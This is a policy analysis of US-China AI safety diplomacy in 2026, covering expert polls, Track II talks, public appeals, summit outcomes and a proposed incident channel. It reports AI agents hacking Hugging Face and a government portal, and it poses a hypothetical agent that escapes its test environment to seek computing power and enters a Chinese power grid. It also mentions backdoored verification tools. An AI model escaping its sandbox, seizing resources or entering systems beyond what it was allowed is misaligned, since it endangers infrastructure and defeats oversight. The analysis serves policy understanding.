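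Six months of consultations before a 2026 United Nations meeting on AI drew more than 1,500 written submissions and showed the same gap. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, which means helping countries develop and use AI. Most other groups put safety first. When scientists propose a testing regime to these governments, they are addressing a problem that many of the governments consider less urgent than capacity-building.

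Kimmel polled two groups of experts on 12 possible topics for official US–China talks. One group had taken part in official dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other worked on unofficial (Track II) talks about AI safety. Both broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the official-dialogue group gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about almost every topic.

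The negotiators may be right, since they have watched such talks collapse. But they may be judging a new subject by past failures, while Track II participants have reason to believe that their own work will produce results. Kimmel's poll cannot show which group is right, though it suggests that experts who want official talks should spend less effort proving that the danger matters and more showing how a particular deal would survive the next crisis over Taiwan.

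When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four topics ranked highest: AI help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state groups; and nuclear risk. Loss of control, the main subject of the Shanghai statement, was not among them.

Agreements also fail when officials want them but lack technical support. In 2015 the American and Chinese leaders promised that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge a hacker's intent. The incident line planned in 2026 could also fail if company engineers aren't involved.

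Expert disagreement can also narrow an agreement. In 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists at an official conference in Geneva designed a network of about 180 monitoring posts to detect nuclear tests. New data from American explosions that autumn suggested that underground tests would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought, and some physicists argued that a country could muffle a bomb by setting it off in a large cavern. American officials who opposed a full ban now had respectable scientific reasons, and these doubts about detection are a large part of why the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

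### Which safety research suits rivals

Even scientists who want to cooperate have to consider what the other side could do with the results. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) asked whether joint work in each research area would speed up dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up or pull ahead, expose other sensitive information, or give someone an opening for sabotage or misuse.

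They applied these to verification (ways to confirm claims about an AI system or the computers it runs on), protocols (agreed procedures and best practices), infrastructure (shared computers and software for safety research) and evaluations (tests of what models can do).

| Area | Speeds up AI everywhere | Helps a rival | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
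| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols did best because countries can write down what they all already know, such as a common definition of an AI incident. For the same reason, they may add the least. Verification did nearly as well because it is meant to confirm claims, not improve models. The main risk is that a partner could hide a backdoor in a jointly built tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

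Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has so many uses. A computing cluster that runs safety experiments can also train a weapon system. Evaluations are a problem because testers have to draw out a model's full ability, and the techniques for doing so can improve a rival's models. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, began as a simple way to improve its answers, and developers have since built the idea into some products. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks also contain specialist knowledge that governments keep secret, and anyone who wants a dangerous model can use a good test to measure how close they are to having one.

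This is awkward because many officials and experts want tests for dangerous capabilities most. Siddiqui's other study, of shared topics in American and Chinese documents, recommended these tests as a subject for talks between the two governments. Both recommendations can be followed if officials share results and general methods but not the test questions. Bucknall and colleagues also consider some work on evaluations fairly safe, such as testing for bias or false content and studying why test results are unreliable.

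The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and none is worse than "moderate". Several of them favour cooperation. Bengio has signed IDAIS statements, and two others work for the Safe AI Forum. The researchers did not rate the benefits of each area, so the table shows where cooperation is least risky but not where it would do the most good. AI systems have also become much better at cyberattacks since the researchers wrote in early 2025, so the techniques in a hacking test are probably more sensitive now.

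### What Track II participants can discuss safely

A year earlier, Guest and Williams had asked the narrower question of what people can discuss at an unofficial meeting without harming national security. They considered two kinds of leak. One is proliferation, in which participants spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems. For instance, some research on how models work internally seems to have helped developers build models that handle longer texts. The other is disclosure of how advanced a country's AI is. A participant might reveal this on purpose to build trust, or by accident while describing what a company is investing in. A rival could then prepare for that country's strengths or attack its weaknesses.

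They concluded that plenty of useful topics carry little risk of either:

- How developers carry out practices such as outside audits and risk assessments before release
- What countries have learned from regulating AI
- Which risks need international agreements, and where red lines should be
- How a catastrophe might happen, including what recent research shows
- Safety methods that do little to make AI more capable, such as detecting when a system behaves abnormally

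On testing, they thought participants could share technical details of how to check whether a model has abilities that would help it evade human oversight. For other tests, they suggested discussing the rules and institutions instead. Scientists can therefore be more open about loss of control than about weapons. But in Kimmel's poll, weapons ranked near the top of the subjects for governments, and loss of control was missing. Unofficial experts can thus share the least detail on a subject that looks most promising for officials, which is a good reason to hold both official and unofficial talks.

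Guest and Williams looked only at agenda topics. They left out espionage against attendees and did not try to decide how much leakage a given gain in safety would justify.

### The objection that cooperation would favour China

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, raise objections beyond leaks. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China gains from anything that slows the leader, because it is behind in advanced models and chips. In their view, inspectors could not verify compliance, because the same model can write both legal briefs and phishing campaigns. They compare AI treaties to the Versailles Treaty, which Germany violated without serious consequences, and want the United States to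 deny China chips, software and talent instead.

Others oppose even holding talks. According to Kimmel, who disagrees with them, they think China gives up very little in direct talks and benefits when drawn-out negotiations delay American action.

Kelly, Beall and Elmgren reply that working together on risks neither country can manage alone "is not a concession". Former US officials appeal more to US self-interest in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, arguing that talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good answer to the charge that only China benefits, but Chinese participants can also learn about American vulnerabilities from the talks. Kimmel would address this by choosing topics on which the two governments' interests match, such as keeping weapons knowledge from terrorists, and leaving export controls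 to the economic talks.

None of these replies defeats the objection to a binding treaty, which is mostly that compliance would be hard to verify. Dodge and Hochberg are right that nobody can count AI models as inspectors count missiles. But their own policy depends on controlling chips, and they describe smuggling and cloud services that already get around the controls. If governments could track chips well enough to deny them to China, they would have part of what they need to verify an agreement. They would still have to find out what the chips were doing inside a data centre, and Bucknall and colleagues say the methods for that are at an early stage. For now, the objection is much stronger against a treaty that limits AI development than against exchanging warnings or writing common procedures.

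The Korea Times reports the opposite suspicion in China, where Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's rise. Dodge and Hochberg fear that a pause nobody could verify would help whichever side cheated. But a pause that both sides could verify would preserve the American lead, which is what Beijing fears. Better verification would therefore answer the American objection and might make the Chinese one worse, unless China got something in return.

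That makes it hard to separate safety from the rest of the rivalry. The Korea Times, like Kimmel, calls for insulating the talks from economic disputes. Sun and Zhang think the United States contradicts itself by offering dialogue on AI while restricting China's access to technology, and they expect the restrictions to make China less willing to cooperate.

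## What researchers asked governments for, and what the United States and China agreed in 2026

Scientists in unofficial talks mostly address officials in private, but researchers and company staff have also made demands in public. Four of their appeals, made between May 2023 and the summer of 2026, can be compared with what the American and Chinese governments then did. The two presidents met in May, September and November 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for incidents. According to the American account, they also agreed that AI should not start major military operations on its own. Some of this comes close to what the appeals asked for, but none of it matches exactly.

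### Four public appeals

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the shortest appeal on 30 May 2023. Its one sentence began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many of the signatories were academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did a few politicians, such as the US congressman Ted Lieu. The appeal contained no specific request, which is probably why both people building the technology and people who feared it could sign.

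Britain gave the friendliest reply. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wrote that the government was looking at the statement very carefully, and about a week later he announced the summit that took place at Bletchley Park. But Sunak had met the same three company heads six days before the statement came out, and that meeting may have influenced him more than the statement did.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked for much more. It urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". It left the choice of red lines to governments, although the organisers suggested some, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command and forbidding systems that copy themselves without permission. Maria Ressa presented the call at the United Nations on 22 September 2025 for three research and policy organisations. More than 200 people signed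 at the start, including scientists, Nobel laureates, the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and a few company staff, among them the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba.

Two days later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. That position would be hard to reconcile with an enforceable global agreement, although Kratsios was not responding directly to the petition.

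In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI that would far outperform people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that such AI could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signers included the researchers Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao; former American officials such as Susan Rice and the retired admiral Mike Mullen; the political strategist Steve Bannon; and Prince Harry. Well over 100,000 members of the public eventually signed too. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has adopted such a ban.

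The three company heads who had signed the 2023 statement did not sign this one. They may have been just as worried about extinction as before, but the 2023 statement would not have required their companies to give up anything, and this one would have stopped them from building what they were trying to build.

More than 1,000 staff of frontier AI companies signed the fourth appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", in the summer of 2026. Surveys have included few such people (the Delphi panel had nine), so their signatures are useful evidence that concern about the speed of AI development extends well beyond universities and campaign groups. But "pacing" is a looser term than "prohibition", and Dario Amodei, who used nearly the same title as the appeal, rejects a pause.

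Some weeks before the September summit, President Trump asked American AI companies not to slow development, so that the United States would stay ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

### What signatures show, and who disagrees

A petition shows what its signers were willing to endorse, but it doesn't record how many people disagreed with it or read it without signing. A thousand company employees could be most of the staff who work on safety or a small minority of everyone who works on AI, and the total alone doesn't show which. A missing name doesn't prove opposition either, since an employee may agree with the whole petition but not want to annoy an employer.

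Vague wording also helps a petition attract signatures, because each added detail puts some people off. Two people who signed the Global Call could want entirely different red lines, one to stop autonomous weapons and the other to stop AI from improving itself.

Many researchers and company leaders reject such limits. The computer scientist Andrew Ng responded to the extinction statement by saying that AI would help people survive pandemics and asteroids, and so should be developed faster. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued that restricting who can build advanced AI would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power. They would rather make society better at withstanding accidents and misuse. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said in 2025 that the way to make AI safe was to develop it in the open, and disagreed with almost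 everything Amodei said about its dangers. Nvidia earns more when companies build faster, but Amodei's company also sells AI, so commercial interest alone does not explain who takes which side.

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI until August 2025, objected to the Statement on Superintelligence on more practical grounds. He thought such statements were counterproductive because nobody could turn them into policy. An official asked to ban superintelligence would have to decide which training runs to forbid, and the statement does not help with that. Its supporters can reply that drafting such rules is the government's job, and that ministers will not assign anyone to do it until they believe the public wants the rules.

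With surveys showing researchers split over speed as well, an official in search of expert backing could find it for almost any pace.

### Three meetings in seven months

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman as saying the two presidents had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments would hold talks about it. The shared concern then was mainly misuse. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) describes both countries as worried about terrorists and criminal gangs.

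The same summit created a Board of Trade, where the two governments can bargain over tariffs. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the board appears to exclude AI and advanced chips, so the AI talks needed a separate forum. Kimmel wrote shortly before the September summit that few details of that forum were available yet. Washington had invited public comments on the Board of Trade, and Kimmel urged it to do the same for AI.

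On 16 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who runs much of Washington's China policy, said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. Bessent met Chinese officials that weekend. By the 21st, the two sides had proposed a system for flagging incidents that threaten national security, according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Bessent said Washington wanted more transparency between the top two AI powers.

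Xi Jinping and Trump talked in the Oval Office on 24 September, and their governments published the results over the next two days. The two governments had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and agreed on a channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, and described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs.

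The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This was the first sign that the dialogue might cover something technical. Exchanging practices is a much smaller step than exchanging test results or accepting each other's tests.

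The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements and said it would not affect the race for AI supremacy.

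Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent's department, the Treasury, was therefore preparing new restrictions on China while it prepared talks with China on shared risks. Bessent sees no contradiction in this, but a Chinese official who thinks safety talks are a cover for containment will disagree.

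### Where the two governments' accounts differ

The published texts of September are nearly identical, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows by quoting both. Outside those texts, the two governments have described their talks quite differently:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology (September) | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout; China "respects the US side's wording" |
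| Trump's position (September) | Trump's own post: leave it "exactly where it is" | Trump said the countries should "strengthen cooperation on AI" |
| Human control (November) | Humans must be involved in military decisions | AI in general must stay under human control |

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes the technology sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and American documents now use "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind. China politely avoided adopting the name in a reply quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on something much narrower. If negotiators ever discussed such a ban, they would first have to agree that it did not cover chatbots.

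The second difference, between what Trump wrote and what China reported him saying, is harder to explain. Hours before the September talks, Trump wrote that AI should stay where it was, that China thought the same, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. The Chinese foreign ministry then published an account in which Trump says that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and calls for more cooperation. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, quotes both and adds that the White House had published no account of its own by the next morning. Trump may have said something different in private, or the ministry may have edited his remarks. In either case, the quotation is better evidence of what Beijing wanted on the record than of what Trump thinks.

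The difference over November matters most because it concerns the only substantive limit on AI that either side announced. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for guarding against AI's safety risks and keeping it under human control. It does not mention military decisions, the incident channel or testing, and it reports no remark by Trump about AI. The Chinese wording could include weapons, since human control of all AI would cover military AI. It could also be just Xi's usual formula, which he had used in September too.

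Bessent gave three different rules in one interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should be "launched" without a person. Under the third rule, a general could approve an operation once and leave thousands of individual strikes to machines. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm each attack or only the operation. It also notes that Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons in human hands. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

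If the rule applies only to launching major operations, it would not restrict current American plans. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that in September the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Most US national security practitioners favour arms control for AI-enabled weapons, but an understanding without a text is much weaker than arms control.

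### Trump on global rules and "reasonable" ones

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI and reject any global mechanism to control it. He said much the same to leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reported that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", although Trump also told the leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful managing.

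Trump sounded different after talking to Xi. He told Fox News, in remarks Frudd quotes, that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but not if the regulations would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". At the White House on 20 November, he spoke of "joint guardrails" and also said that "whoever wins SI wins".

Most of these statements are consistent if Trump objects to institutions that could tell the United States what to do. The United States would be free to interpret a deal between two presidents and to withdraw from it, but would not have that freedom under a UN body with powers of inspection. If so, the United States will keep rejecting scientists' calls for a global regulator, but the same scientists might get some of what they propose through a bilateral deal. This reading is weaker because Trump has not named any regulation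 that would count as moderate. He was reluctant to add any guardrails in September, and only his tone may have changed in the two months that followed.

### An AI agent in the other country's power grid

A hypothetical case can help in judging how useful the incident channel is. Suppose a company in California is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks out of its test environment to look for more computing power and gets into a Chinese electricity company's network. Engineers there find an intruder in the system that balances supply and demand for a province. They can trace the traffic to servers in Oregon, but they can't tell what the intruder is trying to do or whether anyone sent it.

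To Chinese officials this would look like preparation for sabotage, since an enemy planning a war might also want undetected access to the grid. They could disconnect the system, break into an American network in response, or wait. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who warned that it is unclear how one government would assure the other in such a case that no deliberate attack was under way.

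With a working channel, Beijing could ask Washington what was happening. If the company had already told the US government, American officials could reply that a test had gone wrong, list the addresses the agent was using, and say when the company would shut it down. Chinese engineers could check part of this themselves, and if the intruder vanished from those addresses when the Americans said it would, the explanation would be more believable. A warning that arrived before the Chinese had noticed anything would be even more believable, because a saboteur would have no reason to send one.

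Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that when the two governments announced the channel, it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough to use it or what each side would have to tell the other. An AI agent that entered the power grid and changed nothing might or might not qualify, nor is it clear whether an attack on an American hospital would, if a criminal in a third country carried it out with a downloaded Chinese model. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, wondered whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the channel.

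Bessent created the dialogue with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who also leads on economic policy. Neither man's office would normally handle an intrusion into a power grid. Network defenders would have to take an emergency call about one, and they would need permission to share useful information without waiting a week for clearance.

They would also need information to share, and in this case the company would have it first, perhaps only after days of reading logs. The company might hesitate to report an accident that could bring lawsuits, regulation or a Chinese demand for compensation. The September text places no duty on companies, and American companies' safety promises to the White House are voluntary.

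Governments would also have to decide whether to believe that an intrusion was an accident. An intelligence agency caught in a foreign grid could blame a runaway agent, and the more readily governments accept that explanation, the more tempting the lie becomes. Governments would be just as suspicious of a true explanation. Bessent said on CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. He may have meant deliberate attacks, since OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and an Australian government data portal that same year. An American official who took the remark literally would struggle to believe that a Chinese agent had entered a US water system by accident.

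Finally, a hotline helps only if the other side answers. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, Kimmel recalls, the US defence secretary tried to reach China's on a line built for crises, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. China also suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. If either side cuts off the line to show displeasure, it will be unavailable when relations are worst and a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. Still, the line would cost so little to run that it would be worth having if it worked once.

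### Which requests governments met

The table adds two requests from scientists' other statements, because they are closer to what the governments discussed than the four appeals are.

| Request | What the United States and China had done by early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make extinction risk a global priority (2023) | Put AI on the agenda of three presidential meetings and agreed to discuss its "risks and benefits" | Met weakly |
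| Agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 (Global Call) | Reached an understanding on major military actions, by the American account, with no published text or means of checking | Met weakly, on one subject |
| Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees (2025) | No ban; the US government wants to win the race | Refused |
| Pace frontier development (2026) | Trump asked companies not to slow down; China's AI safety framework calls development the "first priority" | Refused |
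| Require testing before release (Shanghai dialogue, 2025) | Bessent expected an exchange of testing practices | Met weakly, if the exchange happens |
| Create an international body with a register of serious incidents (October 2026) | Agreed on a channel between two governments | Met weakly |

The requests described as "met weakly" have progressed to different degrees. Both governments committed to the channel in writing, and it could grow into the shared record of incidents that scientists want. The military understanding is more ambitious but much less certain, because only one side has described it. Testing has progressed least. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention it, and Bessent's reported remarks afterward were about military decisions, chips and competition.

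The 2026 agreement falls furthest short of the Global Call's requests. Its signatories wanted an international agreement with enforcement, but this one covers only the United States and China and has no enforcement. The red line on military decisions does match one of their concerns. However, the presidents are not known to have agreed anything about the behaviour that AI safety researchers fear most, such as systems copying themselves or deceiving their operators.

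The outcome does not closely match former officials' advice either, though they might say the presidents were sensible to start small. AI help with weapons of mass destruction was among the top subjects in Kimmel's poll, but the September text does not name that danger or any other. Only seven former US officials and six people from unofficial talks took part in the poll, too few to represent either group. Still, their advice on this point matches the specialists' fears, and a working group on weapons would not require either country to slow down.

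The refusals of the two most demanding requests were predictable. Before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chan also thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve talks. If Chan is right, Trump could become less willing to talk as the lead narrows and racing becomes more dangerous.

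### Did the appeals or the incidents move the governments?

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, two months after the presidents agreed in Beijing to hold a dialogue, so the summer's incidents cannot explain that agreement. The two governments had also held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024.

Incidents in which developers lost control of AI agents are a better explanation for the channel. The governments announced only talks in May, and the proposal to flag incidents became public in September, after both American and Chinese developers had had such incidents. Bessent also listed uncontrollable agents among the threats that month, which suggests he was not thinking only about terrorists and criminal gangs.

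But rival powers have set up hotlines for reasons unrelated to AI since 1963, when Washington and Moscow opened theirs after the Cuban missile crisis. The September summit also sped up work on military crisis communication, so the AI channel may have been part of a general effort to avoid accidents. Kimmel suggests that governments sometimes want a result to put in a summit document and have little wish to use it. By May, before the attack on Hugging Face, China had also begun to write about AI agents slipping out of control.

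The case that the petitions influenced the agreement is weaker. None of the four mainly asked for an incident channel. They pressed for bans and a slower pace of development, and neither government moved towards those demands. Trump denounced the calls for a slowdown. The appeals may have made concern about AI respectable enough for other officials to act on it, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* links the September agreement to weeks of growing calls for stricter rules from people in technology and politics. But those calls came soon after the incidents, so timing alone cannot separate the effect of the calls from that of the incidents.

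Events and expert advice may also have worked together. Haas's theory holds that officials turn to experts when something unfamiliar happens, and a swarm of agents hacking a company was unfamiliar. Ministers needed someone to tell them whether it was an ordinary security failure, as Yann LeCun thinks, or an early case of AI escaping control. The former US officials who visited China in April to discuss warning signs of loss of control had an explanation ready before the events. If experts influenced the channel, they more likely did so through this kind of quiet preparation than through a list of famous signatories.

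Documents could settle much of this. If an American or Chinese proposal from May or June already included an incident channel, the attack on Hugging Face did not prompt the idea. If the channel first appears in drafts from late July or August that cite the attack as a reason, the attack very probably did prompt it. An official changing position after meeting the signatories, or a draft borrowing the petitions' language on red lines, would be evidence that the petitions had influence. Records of who briefed Bessent and He before their September meeting would show whether outside experts had a part in it.

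Those papers may stay secret for decades, but the details of the channel will be a useful clue much sooner. The channel would look like a response to the summer of 2026 if its rules cover agents escaping during tests and require companies to report the escapes, and like ordinary crisis management if its rules resemble those of the older communication lines between the two armed forces. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to The Standard's *Pyongyang's Beijing pivot* (2026). That is about two weeks before the Global Call's deadline for an agreement on red lines.
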